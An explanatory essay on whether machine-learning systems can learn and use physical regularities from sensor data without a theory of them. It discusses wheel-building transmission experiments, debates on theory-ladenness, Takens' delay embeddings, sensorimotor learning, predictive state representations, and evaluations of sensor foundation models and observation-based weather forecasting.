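# Can machine-learning systems find and use physical regularities without a theory of them?

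## What does it mean to use a physical regularity without understanding it?

A machine-learning program adjusts a large set of internal numbers to fit examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The examples can come from physical instruments. One program may learn to predict from accelerometer readings when a motor will overheat, and another may learn to keep a legged robot upright, although nobody gave either program the laws of mechanics. People have long done much the same, as when sailors used the moon to forecast tides well before Newton explained why this worked.

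A sensor stream is a sequence of readings over time from one or more instruments, such as cameras or thermometers. A physical regularity is a repeatable relation among physical quantities, whether or not anyone can explain it. Any long record also contains coincidences, so a learner needs usable regularities, which improve prediction or control in new cases as well as in the data where it found them. A theory is a compact, stated explanation of what produces a regularity, which a person can use to work out when the regularity will hold and what will happen if conditions change.

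Theory-free learning is learning without supplied equations, physics simulators or built-in physical laws. People still choose the sensors, the goal and the architecture (the layout of the program's adjustable parts). The learner may be a small program for one machine or a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then applied or adapted to many tasks).

### Predicting, controlling and explaining

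Suppose an accelerometer sits on the housing of an electric motor with a worn bearing. A program trained on past recordings may predict from the vibration how hot the bearing will be in ten minutes. This requires only that the relation between current vibration and later temperature stay the same.

Controlling a system takes more than predicting it. A controller, or policy, is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, such as setting a motor's speed. If the operators in the old recordings always slowed the motor when it ran hot, low speed goes with high temperature throughout the record, and a program can use that relation to predict temperature quite well. But a controller based on the assumption that low speed causes high temperature would speed the motor up to cool it. To avoid this mistake, the learner needs data on the effects of actions, which it can get by acting. Reinforcement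 learning does this by training a controller through trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats a policy and a world model as different slices of one joint distribution over actions and future observations. Let hₜ be everything the system has observed and done up to time t, aₜ its next action, oₜ₊₁ the observation after that, and g the task. A policy is a distribution over actions, π(aₜ | hₜ, g). A world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict what its environment will do, including in response to its own actions. In a simple form, it is the distribution p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). A policy need not contain an explicit world model, but according to Zhu, acting well often requires the system to capture the relevant parts of the environment implicitly.

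Neither expression includes a reason why the observation follows from the action. For the motor, the reason might be a pit in one ring of the bearing, which the rolling balls strike at a rate proportional to the shaft's speed. An engineer who knows this can work out the vibration at a speed nobody has recorded, and also knows that a new bearing would stop it. A predictor trained at a single speed may fail at another because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. If the engineer finds the pit only after the program has been predicting well for a year, the result is a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after training of what the system relies on and why it works. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the program itself already contained something like a theory.

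An unmodelled effect is a physical influence on a system that is missing from the model its designers use. Every engineer's model of the motor omits some. The engineer may leave out the slight bending of the shaft on purpose, because the equations are easier without it. The engineer may also overlook an effect that any physicist could have pointed out, such as the afternoon sun warming one side of the housing and shifting the sensor's readings. Or the effect may be unknown to science. Before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, a photographic plate that fogged beside a uranium salt was responding to something no physicist had described.

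A learned controller could in principle use any of these, since its training depends only on whether an effect changes the readings or the score. But most of the evidence concerns effects that somebody omitted or overlooked. This is true even of the electronic circuits that researchers evolved by computer and then struggled to explain. A result that surprises an engineer may only show that the engineer's model was incomplete. To show that a machine had found new physics, someone would have to rule out the known causes, which would take much longer.

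### The wheel experiments

People can also use a regularity without understanding it, and psychologists can try to measure both their use and their understanding. Three laboratories have done so with the same device, a wheel that rolls down a sloping track. Maxime Derex and three colleagues published the first experiment, from Lille, in 2019. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each, and each weight could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements. The arrangement affects the time of descent in two ways. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia (the wheel's resistance to being spun up), so the wheel turns faster. Weights placed off balance, towards the top and the right, give it a better start, but moving them outwards raises the moment of inertia, so the best arrangement is a compromise between the two effects.

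Students took part in 14 chains of five, with five trials each. Everyone except the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the speed of each. To measure understanding, every participant was tested afterwards on which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

On their last trial, first-generation participants built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for the metre of track. By the fifth generation the average was 145.7 metres an hour, which closed about seven-tenths of the gap to the possible maximum of about 154. Scores on the test of understanding went from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10, where guessing at random among the three permitted answers would give 3.3. The statistical interval around that flat trend is wide enough to include a rise of about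 one point over the whole chain.

Derex's group ran another 14 chains in which participants could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, but the wheels improved no faster than before. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 one that covered both, and 18 one that was irrelevant. Those whose theory correctly described only one factor explored mainly the wheels it favoured. They understood that factor better, and the other worse, than people who had inherited no theory. A partial theory can therefore narrow a search, although this finding came from exploratory analysis and should carry less weight than the main result.

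Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon thought the test was at fault. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he writes that they noticed one of the three permitted answers, "no difference", was wrong for every pair. Participants who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points, however well they understood the wheel. The group rebuilt the apparatus, wrote two new tests of 24 items without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. Osiurak concludes that technical reasoning, the ability to reason about how physical things work, has a key role in the growth of technology over generations.

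His result shows that understanding and wheel speed rose together, but it doesn't show that understanding produced the faster wheels. People may simply learn how a thing works by handling it. Derex and Boyd accept that people reason in complex ways about technology in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, part of an exchange over an earlier article from Lyon. They object that the Lyon account neglects the time and energy individuals would have to spend acquiring skills without special abilities for learning from others.

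The third experiment, with 90 participants in Gothenburg, suggests that the main difficulty is measuring understanding. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) used Derex's ten pairs without the "no difference" answer, and also graded each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. Wheel speed was unrelated to test scores but was related to the quality of the written theories, which rose from the first generation to the fourth. Högberg and colleagues explain that participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. However, theories and wheels both improved along the chain, and each participant could read the predecessor's theory, so the correlation does not show whether better theories led to better wheels or the reverse.

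The wheels got faster in all three laboratories, and that part of the finding looks solid. The claim that understanding did not improve depends on Derex's test, which I would not rely on much. The Lille participants also favoured sensible arrangements from the start, whether because of schooling or experience with similar objects, so they were not searching blindly. The experiments support the conclusion that people can improve a device with a partial or wrong theory of it, but not that they can do so with no grasp of the device at all.

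Lacking a theory becomes a problem when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses manioc, a root crop that people have prepared for generations by following steps whose causal purpose they do not know. The recipe works as long as conditions stay the same, but if the usual materials run out, or an old tool has to serve a new task, the cook or toolmaker will often need to know why the technique worked in order to adapt it.

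### How much theory is left in theory-free learning?

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, argued that scientists would soon be able to do without theories. According to a scathing reply, Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), his core argument was that science had always worked by building and testing models, and that very large stores of data and good enough tools for analysing them make this unnecessary. Anderson was writing about science as a whole, but a machine that learns from its own sensors is about as favourable a case for him as one could choose, and even there theory can enter at several points.

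- The choice of sensors. A mercury thermometer is useful because mercury expands steadily as it warms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* makes the general point with a thermometer: if certain theoretical claims behind the instrument were false, its readings would lose their value as evidence, even for a user who had never heard of those claims.
- Preprocessing. An engineer who filters the hum of the mains supply out of a recording before training has already judged that the hum carries no news about the machine.
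- Architecture. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, which amounts to assuming that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it occurs. This is an inductive bias, the kind of pattern that a learning method favours when the data leave several possible.
- Reward. Zhu calls the design of a reward an engineering problem in itself, and mentions task success, time, energy and safety as things that a robot's reward might include. Somebody has to decide how to measure them and how to trade one against another.
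- The simulator. A controller that practises in a simulated world absorbs that simulator's equations for contact and friction, even if nobody wrote an equation into the controller. On a strict definition such learning is not theory-free.

Many philosophers answered Anderson by pointing out that all observation involves some theory. The philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch thinks this answer is true but too easy. In *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, he calls an entirely theory-free science absurd, and he examines two particular methods to find out which assumptions each one needs.

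Pietsch's first case is the classification tree, a method that sorts cases into groups. From a list of recorded conditions, the algorithm picks the one that gives the most information about the outcome, splits the cases by it, and repeats this on each part until it has sorted every case correctly or run out of conditions. Pietsch reads this as an automated form of a method John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. If two cases differ in only one circumstance and their outcomes also differ, Mill's method concludes that the circumstance is causally relevant. The inference is sound only against a fixed background, and the same circumstance may make no difference in another.

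The tree can therefore find real causes only if the investigator has recorded every condition that might matter, the background stays the same across all the cases, the recorded conditions are suitable causal categories for the question, and the cases cover all the relevant combinations. Pietsch concedes that scientists rarely know that all of these requirements are met. Recording more conditions makes it more likely that the true cause is among them, but it also makes chance correlations more likely. A larger number of cases can reduce these correlations.

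The second case is regression, the estimation of one quantity from another. A scientist who fits the straight line y = ax + b has assumed that the relation is straight, and needs some reason from outside the data to think so. Locally weighted regression drops that assumption. For each new point x_q it fits a fresh line, choosing a and b to minimise

Σᵢ K(d(x_q, xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − axᵢ − b)²

where d is the distance between two points and the kernel K gives nearby data more weight than distant data. The method can follow almost any curve. Somebody still has to choose K, though within limits the choice can rest on how well each candidate predicts data held back from the fitting. Pietsch concludes that both methods carry a good deal of external theory, which concerns how to frame the question, and little internal theory about the causal structure of the phenomenon.

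Mel Andrews (2025) holds in *The Immortal Science of ML* that inference from data always requires both theory and evidence, and that neither comes in degrees. Andrews also objects on practical grounds that researchers who try to suppress their assumptions end up mistaking statistical artefacts for structure in the world. Part of the disagreement is over the word "theory". Andrews counts any background knowledge or conception of the subject as theory, and nobody builds a sensor system without some of that. If theory means a stated account of what produces the regularity, Pietsch has the stronger position. The builders of a learning machine can use a great deal of physics to choose its instruments and still give it no account of the pattern it finds.

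Of Pietsch's four requirements, a constant background is probably the hardest for machines that learn from sensors to meet. Bearings wear, rooms warm up and batteries run down, and a builder without a theory of the regularity doesn't know in advance which of these changes will break it.

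## How can a learner turn raw sensor readings into predictions?

Suppose a weight slides back and forth on a frictionless spring, and a sensor reports its position every tenth of a second, with positive numbers to the right of centre and negative ones to the left. If the latest reading is 0.5, the weight may be moving away from the centre or back towards it. The next reading could therefore be higher or lower, and a program that receives only the latest reading cannot tell which. *Numerical Model Construction with Closed Observables* (2015) describes the general difficulty that one observation may not contain enough information to predict the next.

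The missing quantity is velocity. It is part of the system's hidden state, which affects what happens next but can't be determined from a single reading. The program can recover velocity by also keeping the previous reading, since 0.4 followed by 0.5 means that the weight is moving outwards. Nobody has to tell it that velocity exists, because training adjusts the program to reduce its prediction errors. If two histories lead to different next readings, the errors stop shrinking until the program distinguishes those histories. In this sense, prediction forces a learner to recover hidden state, but only as much as affects the readings, so it won't learn the weight's colour.

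### Fitting a rule to the spring

Let the spring complete one cycle a second, and release the weight at 1.000. The first four readings are 1.000, 0.809, 0.309 and −0.309. A program with no mechanics in it might try the rule x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·x(t−1), where t counts readings and a and b are numbers to fit. The four readings give two equations:

0.309 = 0.809a + 1.000b

−0.309 = 0.309a + 0.809b

Their only solution is a = 1.618 and b = −1, so the rule is

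x(t+1) = 1.618 x(t) − x(t−1)

The rule correctly gives 0.309 from 1.000 and 0.809. It also holds at every later moment and for any initial push on the weight. The fit did not use Hooke's law, that a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch, and neither mass nor stiffness appears in the rule.

Quadrupling the mass doubles the period to two seconds. If the weight is again released at 1.000, the next reading is 0.951. From these two readings the old rule predicts 0.539, but the true value is 0.809. The rule then uses its own prediction to calculate the next position as −0.079, just past the centre, but the true value is 0.588.

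A physicist would have avoided the error by calculating the rule's coefficient from the mass m and the stiffness k. The period T is 2π√(m/k), and for readings Δ seconds apart the coefficient is 2cos(2πΔ/T). For the heavier weight the coefficient is 1.902, so the rule predicts 1.902 × 0.951 − 1.000 = 0.809, which is correct.

How much a program loses by having no theory depends on its training. A program trained on a single spring must refit its rule when the mass changes. One trained on springs with many different masses could find a longer rule that works for all of them, which estimates the coefficient from the last three readings as (x(t) + x(t−2)) / x(t−1). For readings of 1.000, 0.951 and 0.809, the coefficient is 1.902 and the next prediction is 0.588, which is correct. The estimate fails when the middle reading is close to zero. The program infers the effect of the mass from past readings,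 as it did velocity, so it can do this only once the heavier weight is moving, whereas a physicist can calculate the new period beforehand.

*Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2018) describes a program that keeps several rules and learns where each applies. The paper defines a theory as a prediction function together with a classifier that decides whether the function applies to a given case. In simulated worlds where a ball crossed regions with different forces, such as gravity and springs, the program learned to predict the ball's next position from the previous two and sorted the regions by their laws without any labels. Position was a good clue there because each law held in its own region. There is no such clue with the heavier weight, because the readings 1.000 and 0.951 could equally come from the lighter weight on a wider swing. A classifier that received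 only those two readings would therefore keep applying the old rule. A theory in Wu and Tegmark's sense also need not explain what produces the regularity.

### Takens' theorem

Most machines have more hidden state than a spring, and few obey so simple a rule. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem that covers a wide class of them. Take a deterministic system whose states form a smooth, bounded surface of d dimensions, so that d numbers are enough to locate a state on any small patch of it. A sensor turns the state into a single number y. Collect m readings, τ seconds apart:

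[y(t), y(t−τ), y(t−2τ), …, y(t−(m−1)τ)]

If m is at least 2d + 1, then for almost any smooth sensor, each state produces a different list. This is a delay embedding. The list identifies the state, and the state determines what happens next, so some function maps each list to the next, and a learner can try to fit it. The spring rule is a very simple case. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) notes that the theorem is closely linked to autoregressive rules of this kind, which predict a quantity from its own past values.

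Lists of 2d + 1 readings have enough dimensions to keep different states from sharing a list. Suppose the states form a closed loop, so that d is 1. Plotting pairs of readings draws the loop on a flat sheet, where it may cross itself, and at a crossing two different states share one list. With three readings, the loop is drawn in three dimensions, where a slight shift separates the strands. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The spring's state takes two numbers, position and velocity, so 2d + 1 is five, but two readings are enough.

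In the technical sense explained in *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024), "almost any" sensor means that the suitable sensors form an open and dense set. Open means that a sensor that works will still work after a small enough change, and dense means that there is a working sensor arbitrarily close to any that fails. A sensor on the spring would fail if it reported only the weight's distance from the centre and not the side, because a weight moving outwards on the right would always produce the same readings as its mirror image on the left. A program could predict those readings perfectly without ever determining which side the weight was on. Timing also matters, since a sensor that reads the spring exactly once a second records the same position every time. According to *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), the quality of a reconstruction is highly sensitive to the choice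 of τ.

The original theorem assumes that the sensor has no noise and nothing random disturbs the system. Mathematicians later extended it to systems with random disturbances, but noisy readings remain a practical problem. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) explains that a delay embedding may place neighbouring states far apart and distant states close together, so a small error in the readings can correspond to an arbitrarily large error in the state. In the spring example, if each reading may be off by 0.01 in either direction, the difference between two readings may be off by 0.02. A speed calculated from readings a tenth of a second apart may then be off by 0.2 units a second, when the top speed is about 6.3. If the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, the error may reach 2 units a second.

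The usual remedy is to use more delays than Takens' theorem requires. Yap and Eftekhari (2014), in *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding*, showed that under certain conditions on the system, the sensor, the number of delays and the sampling time, the embedding is also stable, which limits the damage from noise. The choice of sensor also affects how well a model predicts, even if the theorem covers nearly every sensor. *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) makes this point about chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially.

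Takens proved that a suitable function exists, but not how much data a learner needs to find it or what form the learner's representation of the hidden state will take. In *Symbolic Pregression*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2021) trained a neural network on synthetic video of a moving rocket. One part compressed each frame into a few numbers, and another predicted the next set of numbers from the previous two sets. If one set of internal numbers allows perfect prediction, so does any reversible scrambling of it, and by default the network learned needlessly complicated versions. The numbers became simply related to the rocket's position only after Udrescu and Tegmark added a penalty for complicated dynamics and some spare dimensions.

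### Sensors without labels

The spring program had no built-in mechanics, but its builder had chosen the one reading that mattered. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave their program much less help. It received 29 numbers from a simulated robot and could send back two, with no information about what any of them meant. Twenty-four of the inputs were distances to the nearest object in different directions, one was the battery voltage and four made up a compass. One distance sensor was broken and always returned 0.2. The two outputs set the speeds of the robot's treads.

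The program sent random commands for five simulated minutes, which produced 3,000 observations, and then compared every pair of sensors in two ways. It averaged the difference between their readings over time, because neighbouring sensors tend to give similar values. It also compared how often each sensor's readings fell in each part of the range, which separates one kind of sensor from another. Distance sensors on opposite sides of the robot have dissimilar readings at any given moment, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them, so all 23 working distance sensors were placed in one group. The other six sensors were each placed in a group of their own.

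To find the layout, the program treated the average difference between two sensors' readings as a distance and searched for positions that reproduced all these distances. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The sensors formed a ring, with a gap where the broken sensor belonged.

With this layout the program could measure how patterns of readings shifted around the ring when the robot moved. It tried 32 combinations of tread speeds over 20 simulated minutes, averaged the shift each produced, and extracted the few patterns that accounted for most of the differences. The largest was pure rotation, which the program could produce by driving the treads in opposite directions. The next was forward motion, with both treads driven together. The same methods recovered the square grid of a simulated camera with 25 light sensors, along with its three ways of moving.

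The simulation made the task easier because the sensors had no noise, the robot stopped as soon as its motors did, and nothing else in the room moved. Pierce and Kuipers also gave the learner its statistical methods and the assumption that readings change smoothly. *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, a later paper by Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, described the result as a solution to "a very restricted version of this problem".

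Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, set an algorithm the more abstract task of working out how many dimensions physical space has. The approach draws on Henri Poincaré's suggestion that people acquire the notion of space through changes they can cancel by moving. For example, if an object moves a metre away, walking a metre towards it restores the view.

An algorithm can count these cancellable changes without any information about its sensors. Let p be the number of independent ways in which the readings vary when only the body moves, e the number when only the surroundings change, and b the number when both do. A change that either could produce enters both p and e but only once into b. The number of cancellable changes is therefore

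d = p + e − b

as the Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, the documentation of a later reimplementation, sets out.

The original procedure for estimating these numbers needed unrealistic accuracy. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, replaced it with a more stable one and tested it on a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. The algorithm sent out 300 numbers and received 300, all random mixtures of the real motor and sensor signals. The head had 16 controls, but in each eye the pupil and the eyelids had the same effect on the incoming light, so p was 14. Nine light sources, each free to move in three dimensions, made e equal to 27. When both the head and the lights moved, b was 35, which gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. This matches three-dimensional space, where a rigid object can move in six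 independent ways (three shifts and three rotations), rather than a plane, where it can move in only three.

The algorithm found the number 6 and six head movements, each an arbitrary mixture of shifts and rotations. Philipona and colleagues used their knowledge of rigid motion to interpret this as three-dimensional space, and they had not yet finished a method for separating the rotations from the shifts. The count also depends on what varies. The Neurorobotics Project's documentation mentions that half-closing the eyes can cancel a doubling of the light, so lamps that changed in brightness would probably have added a seventh cancellable change, unrelated to space.

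Neither of these programs learned by predicting its next reading. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) connected the two lines of work. They trained a network to predict what a movable sensor would read after a given motor command, then examined how the network encoded the commands. The training score included no measure of spatial structure. They expected the encoding to reflect which sensor positions are close together if the surroundings stayed still during each movement, and also relative distances if the surroundings shifted between movements as well. With suitable exploration, the encoding captured both. If the surroundings moved at random during each movement, the data should contain no spatial pattern to learn.

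### Describing the world by predictions

A delay list describes a system's current state by what has just happened, but in 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed describing it by what would happen next. In their predictive state representation, the state is a list of the probabilities of a few tests. A test is a sequence of actions and readings, such as driving forward twice and hitting something the second time. Its probability is the chance of getting those readings if the robot takes those actions. If the tests are well chosen, their probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of any other test. For the spring, the next two readings would be enough, because all later readings can be calculated from them using the rule.

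After a history h, suppose the robot takes action a and receives reading o. The new probability of a test q is

p(q | h, a, o) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

where ao is the one-step test that has just come true and aoq is the same test with q added at the end. Both are tests, so the program can calculate their probabilities from the list it already has. Littman, Sutton and Singh showed that if a conventional model needs n hidden states, at most n tests are enough. The attraction for a robot is that every number in the list concerns something that it can do and then check.

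In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) applied the idea of knowledge as prediction to a real robot, although they did not use the predictions as the state. They ran many small learning programs, called demons, in parallel. Each demon estimates the answer to one question, defined by four choices: a way of behaving, a quantity to add up at each step, a condition for ending the sum, and a final amount to add at the end. To estimate how long the robot needs to stop, for example, the behaviour is constant braking, the quantity is 1 per step, the sum ends when a wheel has almost stopped turning, and the final amount is zero.

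A demon could wait for the robot to stop and then correct its estimate. Temporal-difference learning makes a correction after every step instead, by comparing successive estimates. The estimate is a weighted sum v = θᵀφ, where φ is a list of features of the current readings and θ holds the weights. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, give the standard update, which in slightly simplified notation is

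θ ← θ + α · (r + γ·v′ − v) · e

Here r is the quantity just received, v′ is the estimate one step later, γ is the weight given to the future, and α is a small step size. The vector e records which features were active recently, so that their weights are corrected too. Suppose a demon estimates 10 steps to a stop and, one step later, 7. With γ equal to 1, the earlier estimate should have been 1 + 7 = 8, so the error is −2 and the update slightly lowers the weights that produced that estimate.

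The robot, the Critterbot, had wheels, a tail and many sensors. Some of the sensor readings would have been hard to model by hand. Sutton and colleagues mention that servers in the next room could influence the magnetometer. They tested the stopping-time demon on carpet, then with the robot hanging in the air, and then on a wooden floor. After each change, the estimates became accurate again with some practice. As with the heavier weight on the spring, the demon could not work out the new stopping time in advance.

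Horde used a variant of the update that lets a demon learn about one way of behaving while the robot behaves in another. While the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading nearly as well as possible. Training them one at a time, with each in control of the robot, would have taken about 25,000 steps per demon, or twice as long in total.

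Modayil and colleagues then tested how many predictions the same robot could learn at once while it followed the walls of a pen two metres across. It learned 2,160 predictions, one for each of all 53 sensor readings and 487 of the features at each of four timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. Updating all the predictions took 55 milliseconds on a laptop, about half the time between readings. Most of the improvement came within 30 minutes, and the robot learned to anticipate the rise and fall of light as it passed a lamp. When it stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, those predictions were wrong for a while. All the predictions concerned a single way of behaving, a restriction that White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) addressed in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*.

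More training can improve such predictions only up to a limit set by the features. When Modayil and colleagues calculated the best possible weights in hindsight, some error remained because the features didn't contain enough information. People had designed these features, which included no past readings. Many of them combined sensors that were next to each other on the robot, whereas Pierce and Kuipers's program had to discover for itself which sensors were neighbors.

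Sutton still favours this kind of learning, and in 2025 he and David Silver argued that future AI systems will learn mainly from their own experience. The case for keeping past readings is also unchanged, and Zhu's definition of a world model includes them. Today's large models trained on sensor data commonly take in long stretches of readings and learn their own features.

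## What have models trained only on sensor data found?

Archetype AI, a company in Palo Alto, markets one of these large models under the name Newton. Lien, Galindez Olascoaga and colleagues (2024) report in *A Phenomenological AI Foundation Model for Physical Signals* that they trained it on about 596 million observations from 41 public datasets and supplied no physical laws. They claim it can forecast kinds of physical behaviour absent from its training data. This is a company's claim about its own product, and how convincing the claim is depends on how hard the tests were.

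### One model for many sensors

The training data were less varied than the number of datasets suggests. Household electricity meters in London and a group of wind farms supplied 57 per cent of the observations. Road traffic, taxi trips and pedestrians made up another 28 per cent, much of which reflects people's habits rather than the behaviour of a physical system. River flow and sunspots together contributed about one observation in 6,000.

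The model takes one series of readings at a time, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and cuts it into short patches of equal length. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, turns the patches into a single list of numbers that summarises the series. Two much smaller networks use this list, one to reconstruct the original readings and the other to forecast the next ones. Training reduced the squared errors of both, with a weight of 0.6 on the forecast and 0.4 on the reconstruction. Lien and colleagues write that they introduced no inductive bias, which is true only in the sense that nobody built in a law of physics.

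The first test used a 10-pound weight hung from a spring, pulled down and to one side, and released. An accelerometer on the weight took 208 readings a second for 93 seconds. The model received 1,024 readings at a time and forecast the next 128, with no training on this spring or any other. Over 156 such windows, the mean squared error was 0.0097. If this figure is on the model's scale of 0 to 1, the typical error was about a tenth of the range. Always guessing the midpoint of a steady oscillation across that range would give a mean squared error of 0.125, so the model had picked up the oscillation.

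However, the preprint does not compare the spring forecasts with those of any other method. One bounce should take about 0.73 seconds, given the stated stiffness and weight, so the model saw between six and seven bounces and had to forecast less than one. The two-number rule for the frictionless spring would have been a natural comparison. Friction changes the numbers in that rule but not its form, and a program can fit those numbers to the same 1,024 readings.

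The second test used the Seebeck effect, in which a temperature difference across certain materials produces a voltage. Two aluminium strips carried heat between water baths and a block of bismuth telluride, and a sensor recorded the resulting current. The experimenters reduced the recording to one reading a second and smoothed it. The model used about 17 minutes of current readings to forecast the next two minutes. Its mean squared errors in three recordings were 0.00015, 0.00034 and 0.00037.

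These errors are small, but a smooth curve also changes little in two minutes. If the current drifted steadily by only 2 to 3 per cent of its range, repeating the last reading would be just as accurate. Lien and colleagues again report no such baseline. They do report that some forecasts had the wrong shape altogether, probably in part because the model was fitted too closely to the repeating patterns in its training data.

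They did make comparisons on five public datasets, including the oil temperature of an electrical transformer, Turkey's power consumption and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. With no further training, the model's squared forecasting error was on average 23 per cent lower than that of the same network trained only on the dataset being tested. This is evidence that patterns carry over from one source to another. But the Melbourne record has only about 3,650 values, which is very little for training a transformer network from scratch, and the model had already been trained on a lot of electricity demand data before it was tested on Turkey's. It would have been useful to include a third forecast that repeated the readings from a day or a week earlier.

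I don't think these results show a grasp of mechanics or thermoelectricity. The model never received the temperatures of the water baths, so it could not have learned how they determine the current. It continued a curve, and it would have done the same if that curve had come from a cooling cup of coffee. A harder test would be to change the weight or warm one of the baths and see whether the model predicts the result. Researchers have tried similar tests on models of planetary orbits and of video, but Lien and colleagues leave the effects of human intervention to future work.

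### Forecasting by copying

Chaotic systems look like a better test because their curves never quite repeat. Several general forecasting models can predict such systems from a short record without retraining. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) examines how. In earlier work, Zhang and Gilpin had noticed that Chronos, one of the best of these models, often searched its input for a stretch resembling the latest readings and copied what came next.

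They turned this habit into a program of a few lines, with no training and no adjustable parameters. It takes the last D readings, finds the most similar run earlier in the record, and repeats what followed. The D readings are a delay list of the kind in Takens' theorem, so a close match usually means that the system was once in nearly the same state. On the frictionless spring, two readings are enough to find the matching point in an earlier cycle and copy the motion exactly. If somebody changes the weight on the spring, copying fails until the record contains a full cycle of the new motion.

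Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with six pretrained models on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Each model received 512 readings of one variable and forecast the next 300, a span of ten Lyapunov times. A small error grows about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time. Copying had the lowest forecasting error and best reproduced the long-run distribution of values, using about a millionth of the computation that Chronos needed. In three of the models, the forecast oscillations often faded quickly to a flat line at the average. Two of these models had been trained to minimise squared error, which favours a guess in the middle of the possible outcomes when the future is uncertain.

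Copying had a less clear advantage outside these systems. On measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, it had a mean absolute error of 0.083 over 50 steps, against 0.111 for Chronos, the next best. On simulated turbulence, a model called Moirai did slightly better than copying, and on recordings of heartbeats the ranking depended on the measure of error. Chronos also beat copying when the record was short, apparently because it can continue a local trend. So at least one of the models can do more than copy, although nobody has identified exactly what else it does.

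Copying improves with a longer record at a rate that depends on the system. If a system's typical states fill a region of dimension d, the distance from the present state to its closest match in a record of length L shrinks roughly as

L^(−1/d)

and the error of the next prediction shrinks with it. When d is 2, four times as much data halves the error. When d is 10, halving it takes about a thousand times as much. The dimension need not be a whole number, and Zhang and Gilpin found that its estimated values tracked the measured rates of improvement closely.

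They suggest that a model that cannot beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. But beating copying doesn't prove that a model has learned the physics, since it might be using a better statistical trick. They therefore recommend tests that copying cannot pass, such as inferring a quantity nobody measured or forecasting after the system has started behaving in a new way. Their experiments did not include Newton, so it is unknown whether Newton copies. But a spring that has just bounced six times is close to an ideal case for copying, apart from the friction.

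### Weather from observations alone

The atmosphere is too complicated to forecast by finding a past state that matches the present one. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two matching weather patterns over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. A model that forecasts the world's weather therefore has to combine patterns from different places and times.

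Machine-learning models already forecast the weather very well, but most of them learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. Forecasting centres make reanalyses by combining observations with the output of a physical model. As *Learning from nature* (2025) explains, the physical model fills the gaps between observations, and a network trained on the result learns the physical relationships contained in it. Although the network has no equations of its own, those in the physical model influenced nearly all of its training data.

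The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has tried to remove this dependence with GraphDOP (Alexe et al., 2024), a system that learns directly from observations. These include readings from weather stations, balloons and buoys, and above all satellite measurements of radiation, which depend on temperature, moisture, cloud and the surface at once. Its training data run from 2004 to 2021.

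GraphDOP takes 12 hours of observations, scattered irregularly over the globe, and predicts the observations of the next 12 hours. One network maps the observations onto an internal mesh with points about 111 kilometres apart. A second moves this state forward in time, and a third converts it into the reading a given instrument would give at any chosen place and time. For longer forecasts, GraphDOP takes its own predictions as input. The numbers on the mesh have no prescribed meaning and, like the hidden velocity of the spring, only have to support good predictions.

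Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP's forecasts for the winter of 2022–23 with those of ECMWF's physical model. A day ahead, GraphDOP's error for air temperature two metres above the ground was 15 per cent lower at weather stations worldwide. At three to five days, it was still better in the tropics but worse in the Northern Hemisphere. The comparison favoured GraphDOP because its forecasts started from observations about five hours more recent and the physical model's output was not statistically corrected. Such correction can lower the physical model's temperature errors at stations by 10 to 15 per cent, which would remove most of GraphDOP's advantage.

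The physical model was significantly better overall at predicting microwave satellite readings that reflect atmospheric temperature at different heights, but GraphDOP beat it in the tropics on the channel most sensitive to the lower atmosphere. For most quantities, GraphDOP was more accurate than the seasonal average up to about five days ahead. Its developers accepted that it was not yet close to the best physical forecasts at that range.

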